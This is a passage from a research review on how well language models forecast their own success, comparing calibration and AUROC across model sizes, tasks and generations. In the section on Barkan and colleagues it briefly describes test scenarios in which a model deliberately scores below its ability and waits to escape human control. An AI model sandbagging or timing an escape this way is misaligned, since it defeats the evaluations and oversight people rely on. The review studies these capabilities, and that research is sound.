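A small model might have no information about which questions it can answer, or it might have the information but fail to use it when prompted. Fu and colleagues tested how much of the gap between small and large models training could remove. They trained each model directly on the yes-or-no judgement, using labels based on whether the model's own answers were correct. They did this in the main experiment and in a second one with 5,000 training questions, 1,000 test questions and stricter marking of answers.

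| Model size | AUROC before | AUROC after | Second experiment, before | Second experiment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.519 | 0.732 | 0.523 | 0.801 |
| 1.5B | 0.529 | 0.784 | 0.527 | 0.824 |
| 3B | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.724 | 0.830 |
| 7B | 0.724 | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| 14B | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.756 | 0.850 |
| 32B | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.812 | 0.844 |

In the main experiment, the 32B model's lead over the 0.5B model shrank from 0.30 to about 0.10. In the second experiment, it shrank from 0.29 to 0.04, and the 7B model ended slightly ahead of the 32B.

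The smallest model's result is harder to interpret because its accuracy fell from 20% to 6% during the training. It also favoured "no" on every question. It could still have an AUROC of 0.732 because some of its low forecasts were higher than others, but it now had far fewer correct answers to rank. Fu and colleagues also trained a version on facts first and then on the judgement. That version answered 22% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.730, so the fall in accuracy probably doesn't explain the gain.

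The 1.5B model is better evidence. Its accuracy rose by 2 points, while its AUROC rose from 0.529 to 0.784, which cut the 32B model's AUROC lead from 0.29 to about 0.05. The 1.5B model also still gave both replies, favouring "yes" on 68% of the questions it got right and 28% of those it got wrong.

So most of the size gap in these models disappears with fairly little training. The small models may already have had the information, and the training taught them to report it. But a model could also learn new information from the labels. Several thousand examples could teach it that it usually fails on questions about obscure people or exact dates, which it may not have represented before. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In either case, 1.5 billion parameters are enough to do the ranking almost as well as 32 billion, so the weak result before training doesn't reflect a hard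 limit on what a small model can represent.

The internal measurements are consistent with this but don't prove it. Fu and colleagues corrupted the words naming a question's subject, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to find where the yes-or-no judgement recovered. In all six model sizes, the part of the signal from the end of the prompt rose mainly after about two-thirds of the layers. The small models therefore seem to form their judgement at a similar relative depth to the large ones, although the small models' judgement was nearly uninformative.

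The training doesn't always work. Two LLaMA-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, started at AUROCs of 0.520 and 0.525 and ended at 0.500, although they learned new answers when Fu and colleagues trained them on facts. Fu and colleagues infer that labels alone may not be enough to produce a useful judgement. But the trained models may have given every question the same forecast, in which case the training could have failed for a more mundane reason. The method is also sensitive to the learning rate. After LLaMA-3.1-8B was trained on facts and then on the judgement, one learning rate reduced its accuracy to 8.6%, while a rate half as large left it at 73.5%.

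### Stated confidence in larger and smaller siblings

Users mostly see a model's stated confidence, which studies often report is better calibrated in larger models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) used SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, and asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence that it was correct. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) repeated the test with questions in Chinese and found the same result for both pairs. Calibration also improved with each increase in size across the 3B, 7B, 32B and 72B Qwen2.5 models. All the models were overconfident when they stated a confidence above 50%.

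The models gave these percentages along with their answers, so the percentages express confidence in an answer already produced rather than a forecast of whether the model could answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the two mini models also answered fewer questions correctly than their larger counterparts, which alone could make them look worse calibrated.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested several families of small models on ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Within each family, larger models were more accurate and had lower calibration error (ECE). But the median stated confidence hardly changed with size, staying between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to this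 high confidence.

The same explanation probably accounts for much of the SimpleQA result, but not necessarily all of it. OpenAI's researchers also asked each question repeatedly and used how often a model gave an answer as the measure of its confidence in that answer. The larger models were better calibrated on this measure too, which a habit of writing "90%" can't explain.

The apparent benefit of size also depends on the questions. In the study of small models, Qwen2.5-7B needed almost no correction to its stated confidence on ARC. On TruthfulQA, its best correction was a temperature of 8.94, where 1 means no change and higher values make each confidence less extreme. A model's calibration on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of its calibration on others.

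*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model of a generation had the lower (better) Brier score in every commercial family it tested. The widest gap was between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Flash-Lite would have done better by stating 50% confidence every time, which gives a score of 0.25. These scores don't separate better self-assessment from higher accuracy, so *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compares small and large models from the same family with accuracy controlled.

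On medical questions about images, larger models did not show the usual improvement in calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared models from the same family at sizes of about 2 billion, 7 to 8 billion and over 30 billion parameters. As size increased, calibration error fell in 8 of 15 comparisons and rose in 7, with a slight rise on average. Larger models tended to be more accurate but stayed about as overconfident, so their confidence must have risen along with their accuracy.

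### A study that found no benefit from size

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) reached a different conclusion about discrimination in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. They tested five models on TruthfulQA, general academic questions from MMLU and medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA. Accuracy was much lower in the smaller models, but AUROC was not. On MMLU, the best AUROC for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral model was 0.72, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4.1.

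These figures use whichever of nine scoring methods worked best for each model on each set of questions. Kapikiran and colleagues chose the best method using the same questions they report results on, which makes every figure somewhat optimistic and can hide a method's failure on a particular model. The table uses their full results to compare the models on a single method, P(True), and lists them from largest to smallest (the size of GPT-4.1 isn't public).

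| Model | Accuracy on MMLU | AUROC on TruthfulQA | AUROC on MMLU | AUROC on MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 38% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 35% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Choosing the best method hid large differences between methods. GPT-OSS-120B was at chance with P(True) on all three sets but reached 0.74 on MedMCQA with a score based on the likelihood of its answer. However, this table also shows no upward trend with size, so the choice of method can't fully explain the disagreement with Fu and colleagues.

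A more important difference is that these models judged finished answers. Each model judged its own, and Kadavath and colleagues found that a small model's answers are easier to sort into right and wrong. A large model's mistakes tend to be more convincing, which may cancel some of its advantage as a judge. Fu and colleagues asked for a forecast before there was any answer, so their small models did not benefit from having easier answers to judge.

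The five models also come from five different series, with different training. The prompt asked whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", while the grader only checked whether it matched the reference answer. An accurate but unhelpful answer could therefore get a low score for reasons unrelated to correctness. The grader was GPT-OSS-120B, one of the five models tested.

Within the same family and with the same method, a larger model also seems better at judging its finished answers. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, measured P(True) in the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the harder questions in ARC, its AUROC was about 0.77 in the smaller model and 0.89 in the larger, while accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. The average likelihood of the chosen answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.56 in both models. The AUROC for their total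 likelihood rose from 0.69 to 0.75, a smaller gain than for P(True).

On TruthfulQA, the benefit of scale depended on the wording of the prompt. With one prompt, AUROC rose from 0.55 for the smaller model to 0.67 for the larger one. With another, which presented the task as an audit, the smaller model scored 0.62 and the larger one again scored 0.67. Misconceptions are hard for this method because a model that has learned a false claim may also approve it when asked to check it.

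Phalod found no such pattern across families. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B, but its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.46 on ARC with the standard prompt. The model's accuracy on ARC was only 28%, close to guessing among four options, so the experiment's scoring method may not have suited it.

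## Does the skill carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

Language models are familiar with trivia and school science because their training text contains a great deal of both. They may judge their own chances of success less accurately on unfamiliar tasks, but a task can be unfamiliar in several ways. It may be harder than the ones the model usually gets right. Its subject may be rare in the pretraining text, like local news in a language with few readers online. Or it may differ from the data on which researchers trained the self-judgement, as when a predictor trained on trivia has to forecast success at writing code. A single task can be unfamiliar in all three ways, but they don't all shift forecasts in the same direction.

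### Harder tasks

Overconfidence rises whenever forecasts fall by less than success does. Take a model that forecasts 80% on one set of tasks and succeeds on 80% of them. On a harder set it forecasts 65% and succeeds on 40%. The forecasts moved in the right direction, but

$$\Delta\,\text{overconfidence} = \Delta\,\text{mean forecast} - \Delta\,\text{success rate} = -15 - (-40) = 25 \text{ points}.$$

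When a model's forecasts change less than its success rate, it can also be underconfident on easier tasks. If its success rate rises to 95% but its forecasts rise only to 86%, the forecasts are 9 points too low. So overconfidence on hard tasks doesn't by itself show that a model misjudges its ability on unfamiliar ones.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and it is well known in people. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) measured it in 11 models with a test called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that its guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers can calculate the true probability for any guess from US life tables, so they can vary the difficulty while keeping the subject and wording the same.

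With a margin of 20 years, the models' average confidence was 80.5% and their true probability of success was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points. With a margin of one year, their confidence was 34.2% and their true probability of success was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. Their confidence fell by 46 points between the two conditions, while their probability of success fell by 82.

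Individual models differed widely from these averages. Michael and colleagues fitted a line to each model's overconfidence against question difficulty. A slope of 0 means roughly that confidence falls as fast as the best achievable success rate, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.168 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models. The two groups' guesses were about equally good, with mean scores of 54.2% and 52.8%, so success rates don't explain the difference. Reasoning training may not explain it either, since the chat group includes older and much smaller models. Difficulty is also unusually easy to work out in LifeEval, because a model that remembers the life tables can calculate its chances.

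LifeEval measures confidence in a guess the model has already made. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) also collected forecasts made in advance. They tested three models on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level, in batches of ten. In one condition, the model answered the ten questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it only estimated how many it could answer, and a separate prompt collected the answers.

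The table shows the models' average calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, for the three expert-level subjects and for high-school and college biology, where they got about 88% to 95% of the questions right.

| Model | Expert level, after answering | Expert level, in advance | Easier biology, after answering | Easier biology, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 39 | 17 | 7 | 14 |
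| Claude 3 Sonnet | 50 | 16 | 9 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 16 | 5 | 5 |

Forecasting in advance greatly reduced the error on expert questions, but it increased the error on easy ones for Llama and Claude. This would happen if these two models had mostly just lowered their forecasts, and Xu and colleagues did find that their forecasts stayed fairly flat as accuracy changed. GPT-4o's forecasts followed difficulty more closely, though less closely than people's did in an earlier experiment with different questions.

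Forecasts responded more strongly on the terminal tasks discussed earlier, where mean forecasts fell nearly as much as success rates did from the easier benchmark to the harder one.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of fields, written by subject specialists, mostly academics. Models state their confidence along with each answer, so the results show how well they judge finished answers. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's public leaderboard, reports that at the exam's release in 2025 models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80%. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than expected calibration error (ECE) does.

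Part of the overconfidence on novel material in these figures comes from how the organizers chose the questions. They advanced a question only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly or done no better than chance on it. This filter removed questions those models could answer but kept any they got wrong with high confidence. The filter did not use newer models, so their results are a fairer test.

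Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident when it is confident and right. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an investigation by FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's team partially replicated this finding.

The first four rows below are figures that the encyclopedia article took from Scale in February 2026. The last three are the top three models on Scale's leaderboard in autumn 2026. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error to give an upper limit on the model's mean stated confidence, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between that confidence and accuracy.

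| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Third place, autumn 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Second place, autumn 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| First place, autumn 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

The leader's calibration error is less than half of what models had at release, but its stated confidence may have been as high as 94%, so higher accuracy could account for most of the improvement. This can't be true of the second-place model, whose average stated confidence was at most 67%. The second- and third-place models are about equally accurate, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51, respectively. Further down the leaderboard, models with about 20% accuracy have calibration errors from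 34 to 72.

So models of similar ability differ widely in how overconfident they are on this exam, and very high confidence on hard questions isn't inevitable. The leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the better-calibrated models also assign higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones.

### Subjects that are rare in the training text

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tried to separate the effect of an unfamiliar language from that of unfamiliar knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated their chances of success before and after answering, as in Kale's study of seven models. Kale translated the trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi, a language of western India, and native speakers wrote 201 new questions from Marathi news reports, such as where in the city of Nashik a tribunal halted tree felling in 2022.

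Translation had little effect on the calibration error of the in-advance forecasts, which changed by −0.009 to +0.051 depending on the model and subject. Most of these changes were within the margin of error. The local questions gave very different results.

| Model and questions | ECE, in advance | AUROC, in advance | ECE, after answering | AUROC, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, English trivia | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.194 | 0.606 |
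| GPT-5.4, local Marathi | 0.421 | 0.521 | 0.287 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English trivia | 0.071 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, local Marathi | 0.378 | 0.558 | 0.255 | 0.616 |

The calibration error of the in-advance forecasts more than doubled for GPT-5.4 and rose fivefold for Claude. AUROC fell by about 0.1 for Claude and by less than 0.05 for GPT-5.4, a drop too small to distinguish from noise with 201 questions. But GPT-5.4's forecasts were already close to chance on English trivia, so their AUROC had little room to fall.

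Answering first barely changed calibration on English trivia, but it reduced the error on the local questions by more than 0.12 for both models. Gaps in a model's local knowledge may only affect its confidence once it has tried to answer.

Kale doesn't give success rates for the local questions, so it is hard to tell how much the models adjusted their forecasts for them. If Claude had made the same forecasts as on English trivia and succeeded 30 percentage points less often, its calibration error would have risen by roughly as much as it did. Kale also points out that the local and translated questions differ in other ways. For example, human graders gave partial credit on the local set. Equally obscure questions about English-speaking towns would be a useful comparison, because the models may fail on minor news events from anywhere.

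Kale also had annotators sort 200 wrong answers by cause. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, 84% before the attempt and 76% after it. This suggests that forecasts give little warning of fabrication. However, annotators used this category only when the model had stated the false claim confidently, and they counted hedged answers as gaps in knowledge. This sorting rule partly explains the high confidence after the attempt.

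### Predictors on tasks they weren't trained for

Kadavath and colleagues tested transfer directly in their P(IK) experiments. They trained the head of the 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone and had it forecast success on four other kinds of task: arithmetic, short Python functions, GSM8K (school maths word problems) and LAMBADA (predicting the missing last word of a passage). They then trained another version on everything except GSM8K.

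| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on all but GSM8K | Brier, trained on all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |

The head trained only on trivia was better at ranking arithmetic problems than trivia questions, perhaps partly because arithmetic problems vary more in difficulty, which raises AUROC. Its probabilities were much less accurate than its ranking. Training on arithmetic raised the AUROC by only 0.06 but cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained head gave low probabilities to nearly every item, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast.

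GSM8K is the only task in the last two columns that the head was not trained on, so its rise in AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 is the evidence that varied training helps on unfamiliar tasks. The Brier scores on GSM8K are less informative because the model failed most of the problems.

Self-assessment improved with model size on unfamiliar tasks as well as on trivia. AUROC on arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA generally rose from the smallest model to the largest, and calibration improved on arithmetic and Python but not on LAMBADA. Kadavath and colleagues tested only the largest model on GSM8K.

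The miscalibrated heads were mostly underconfident on new tasks. On GSM8K, the head trained only on trivia mostly gave probabilities that were too low. After the broader training, its calibration improved, but the remaining error was overconfidence. The direction of the error therefore depended on the training tasks, and unfamiliar tasks don't always make a predictor overconfident. Stated confidence may show a different pattern because a head isn't trained to imitate how people talk, so it doesn't pick up their tendency to say "90%".

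The heads also responded to information that had never appeared in their training prompts. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18% when the question appeared alone and 78% when it followed a Wikipedia article containing the answer. On GSM8K, P(IK) rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct hint. It also rose, though less, with a misleading hint, and fell when the hint belonged to another problem. A head that had only memorized which topics the model knows could not respond this way.

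A small change of format can worsen a model's self-assessment even when the subject is familiar. As described earlier, the same 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, so it was in effect overconfident that one of the other options was right. But when Kadavath and colleagues showed it one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false, the model was well calibrated except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. It could therefore judge single options reasonably well, and it probably struggled with "none of the above" because it had to combine several such judgements into a choice. Including "none of the above" also made some questions ambiguous, though Kadavath and colleagues considered it sensible for the vast majority of the MMLU questions they used.

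More recent work with probes found a similar limit to transfer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded six open models' activations at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations for trivia questions that the model went on to get right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference:

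$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation for a new question and $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score means the activation lies further towards the "right" side. The experiment tests only whether the ranking transfers, because the score isn't a probability. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models, both for this score and for the confidence that the models stated as a percentage.

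| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The probes transferred well to most factual questions but barely at all to GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that a model represents success at recalling facts differently from success at arithmetic. But the trivia probes did well on simple sums, which doesn't quite fit this explanation. The difficulty seems to lie with problems that take several steps. Probes generally worked reasonably well on the dataset they were trained on, so success on GSM8K wasn't inherently unpredictable. The models also solved between 11% and 44% of the GSM8K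 problems, so there were enough successes and failures to rank.

The study provides weak evidence that size helps. On the four test sets other than trivia and GSM8K, the probes' average AUROC was about 0.80 for the two largest models (70 and 32 billion parameters) and between 0.75 and 0.77 for the four small ones. But the 70-billion-parameter model's probe had the worst transfer to GSM8K, at 0.499. Probes also did not always do better than stated confidence on new tasks. For the same model, stated confidence scored higher on both GSM8K, at 0.598, and simple arithmetic, at 0.913 compared with the probe's 0.835.

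### Ranking and level

Ranking questions by difficulty seems to transfer better than getting the level of confidence right, but mainly to tasks where success depends on something similar, such as recalling a fact or doing a short sum. The trivia-trained head put arithmetic problems in nearly the right order but got the level wrong, and on LAMBADA it did badly at both. The factual tests in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues resemble the arithmetic case, at least in ranking, while GSM8K is closer to LAMBADA in both studies.

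The two problems need different amounts of new data. If the forecasts mostly rank successes above failures, a modest sample of results from the new task can show how far to raise or lower them. If they don't, no such adjustment will help, and the predictor has to learn from the new task.

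## Do newer and more capable models forecast their success better?

Model generations differ in size, data and later training, so comparing them can't show which of these caused a trend. Even the subject matter of the training text can affect forecasts. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), a post that accompanies their paper, notes that future models will probably have read studies showing that language models are overconfident. A model that learned this might lower all its forecasts, which would improve its calibration but not its discrimination.

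The absence of a trend is somewhat easier to interpret. If greater capability were enough to improve forecasts, every company's models should forecast better as they become more capable. When some families don't, either capability isn't enough or something else in their training cancelled the benefit.

### Forecasts on coding tasks

In their first experiment, which used 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, Barkan and colleagues compared the in-advance forecasts of Llama, GPT and Claude models. They ordered the models in each family by a capability score averaged over four benchmarks.

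Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, as measured by AUROC. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with capability. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC appeared to rise, though most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

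The fall in Claude's overconfidence is weak evidence of better self-assessment. BigCodeBench is one of the four benchmarks in the capability score, so models with higher scores will tend to succeed more often on these tasks, and their overconfidence will fall unless their forecasts rise just as fast. More capable Llama and GPT models presumably succeeded more often too, but their overconfidence showed no trend, which suggests that their forecasts rose along with their success. The rise in Claude's AUROC is better evidence, although AUROC also tends to increase with accuracy.

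The newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, ran with hidden reasoning switched off, which may not show them at their best.

The companion post, from July 2025, deals with success rates more directly. It covers five models per family and uses their forecasts in three imagined scenarios. In one, a model receives offers of contracts that pay 1 for a solved task and cost 1 for a failed one. The researchers reweighted the tasks so that every model would succeed on exactly half of them. The expected profit per offer is then

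$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TPR} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of solvable tasks that the model accepts and FPR is the share of unsolvable tasks that it accepts. Perfect foresight earns 0.5, and accepting everything earns 0.

A model that acts on its forecasts should accept any contract it gives more than a 50% chance of success. GPT-4.1's forecasts were so high that it would have accepted every contract and earned nothing. With the best threshold in hindsight, it would have earned about 0.1, a fifth of the maximum. Llama-3-70B, the least capable of the fifteen models, had the highest expected profit because it was less overconfident than the others.

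The other two scenarios involve a model that deliberately aims for a test score below its true ability, and a model that waits for a good opportunity to escape human control. Across the three scenarios and three model families, the researchers found no improvement with capability in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was that more capable Claude models came closer to a deliberately low target score.

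Higher success rates could produce this exception without any change in the forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts a 90% chance of success on every task and has a target score of 30%. It will try on a third of the tasks and deliberately fail the rest. If it succeeds on 50% of the tasks it tries, it scores about 17%. Raising that success rate to 60% brings the score to 20%, which is closer to the target even though the forecasts are identical. The evidence that newer Claude models discriminate better therefore comes mainly from the later paper, which added Claude Sonnet 4.5.

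In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models correct themselves after seeing their own failures. Each model received nine contracts in a row, each with a 50% chance of being a task it could solve, and learned the outcome of every contract it accepted. The prompt included a warning that earlier failures were a sign of overconfidence. More capable models tended to learn more, with exceptions. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more profitable, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The gains came mostly from accepting fewer contracts, since AUROC improved only slightly. After nine contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

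### Ranking questions by difficulty

Asking a model to rank questions avoids the problem of overconfidence, because only the order matters. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, gave 15 models groups of four MMLU questions and asked them to sort each group from easiest to hardest for themselves. The models answered the questions separately. The researchers then calculated the share of pairs each model had ordered correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

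Larger models scored around 70% and smaller ones around 60%. Some of this gap may reflect how well the models followed instructions, because smaller models more often replied in the wrong format, which counted as an error.

The definition of difficulty is a bigger problem. A question the model got wrong counted as harder than one it got right. If it got both right or both wrong, the question on which it used more tokens counted as harder. The larger models' average accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on the group. At 80% accuracy, two questions have the same outcome about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and at 88% this rises to 79%. Most of a strong model's score therefore depends on predicting which question will take more tokens. For a model that gets half the questions wrong, only about half the pairs depend on token count. Because the benchmark measures somewhat different skills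 in strong and weak models, the 10-point gap isn't clear evidence that the strong ones are better at forecasting success.

Ezra and colleagues conclude that greater size or capability doesn't consistently help models predict their own behaviour. Their overall score also includes two tests unrelated to success, which measure how well models predict the words they would associate with a given word and whether they would refuse a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest general ability of the 15 models but scored only 50% overall, partly because it scored 32% on the refusal test. It scored 71% on the difficulty test. Across all the models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.59 with general ability. This is a fairly strong relationship, though Ezra and colleagues call it "not very high". With only 15 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85.

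They also asked each model to write a question that it would probably get wrong. A small Llama model wrote "What is the capital of France?", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one about the exact value of the gravitational constant. Nearly all the models then answered their own questions correctly. However, the prompt also required the model to supply the right answer, which rules out most of the questions it would really get wrong. The result is therefore weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems, for both strong and weak models.

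### Do models act on their confidence?

A model might have useful information about its chances of success and still state a poor percentage. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore tests models' behavior, using a method adapted from research on animals. In the Delegate Game, the model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, whose earlier answers are shown in the prompt. The aim is for the team to get as many questions right as possible, so a model that can tell which questions it would miss should pass those to the teammate.

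Ackerman tested 17 models on science and factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. He compared each model's decisions with whether it had answered the same questions correctly in a separate test. His main measure was a partial correlation, the correlation that remains after removing the effect of visible features such as topic and question length. Newer models had higher partial correlations on three of the four question sets, and on the fourth the trend narrowly missed statistical significance. But the correlations were low, at most 0.3.

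For multiple-choice questions, Ackerman also measured a model's uncertainty by the spread of its token probabilities over the options. Newer models' decisions followed this measure more closely as well, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models therefore seem to make more use of their confidence, which is also more accurate.

Some of the trend may come from the comparison with the separate test. When models chose to answer in the game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given on the test. Weaker models were less consistent, so their test results were a poorer guide to their answers in the game. The advantage of newer models shrank when Ackerman removed the changed answers, but it didn't disappear.

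GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two of the newest models, did worse than the trend would predict. Ackerman suggests that GPT-5's result may reflect a reluctance to delegate. Such reluctance limits how strongly a model's decisions can correlate with its results. If a model would fail 40% of the questions but delegates only 5%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.28, even if it would have failed every question it delegates. A low correlation for such a model is therefore weak evidence of what it knows. Ackerman found that Opus 4.1's explanations of its decisions were often contradictory, which suggests that no stable sense of confidence was guiding those decisions.

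Models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were linked to more delegation where models did better, or less where they did worse. For example, several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them.

In practice, the ability to delegate well brought little benefit. A team should do better than either member alone if the model hands over the right questions, but only the team with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) did, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short factual ones. In most other cases, the team would have done clearly better if its stronger member had answered everything.

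Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can predict what it would answer, rather than whether it would be right. The model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without seeing that answer, and has to choose a different one. Newer and larger models again did better, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. The models that did well here weren't always the ones that delegated well, so the two abilities seem partly separate.

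### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 524 questions. On five of the battery's six tasks, the model answers a question and then decides whether to keep or withdraw its answer. Cacioli scores these decisions with the withdraw delta:

$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right}).$$

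A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a delta of 30 points. Delta measures a model's confidence after it has answered, so it isn't directly comparable with Barkan and colleagues' forecasts.

Cacioli compared models of different sizes within each of three families, using a task designed to test calibration. The table also gives the average over all five tasks when the paper reports it.

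| Model | Withdraw delta, calibration task | Withdraw delta, average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 235B Instruct | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| Qwen Coder 480B | 11.2 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.4 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Gemma 1B | 18.3 | – |
| Gemma 12B | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 27B | 16.7 | 10.9 |

On the calibration task, the delta falls with size for Qwen, rises for GPT-5.4 and stays about level for Gemma. Cacioli concludes that no universal scaling law holds. That may be right, but the individual trends are uncertain. The calibration task has only 90 questions, and each model answered them once. If a model got 20 wrong, withdrawing one more of those answers would raise its delta by 5 points, about the size of each step in the GPT-5.4 family. The largest Qwen model also differs from the others in more than size, because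 it is a coding specialist. It has the highest five-task average of the three Qwen models. Only the rise for GPT-5.4 appears in both the calibration delta and the five-task average.

The withdraw delta also depends on how often a model withdraws answers, whether right or wrong. Four Gemini models and a reasoning version of Qwen 80B kept at least 95% of their answers overall, so their deltas were near zero. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although it got every question right on four of the tasks. A graded confidence rating might show that these models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but a binary choice hides this if they nearly always choose the same option.

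In Cacioli's results, the correlation between accuracy and average delta was 0.16, which indicates almost no relationship. Cacioli nevertheless describes the rankings by accuracy and by withdraw delta as largely inverted, which would put the most accurate models among the worst at monitoring themselves. Some models fit that description, such as GLM-5, which was first in accuracy and ninth in withdraw delta, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was thirteenth in accuracy and second in withdraw delta. But GPT-5.4 nano was near the bottom of both rankings. Cacioli also cites the same inversion in an earlier study of four small models, but that study's ranking changed after its faulty grader was corrected.

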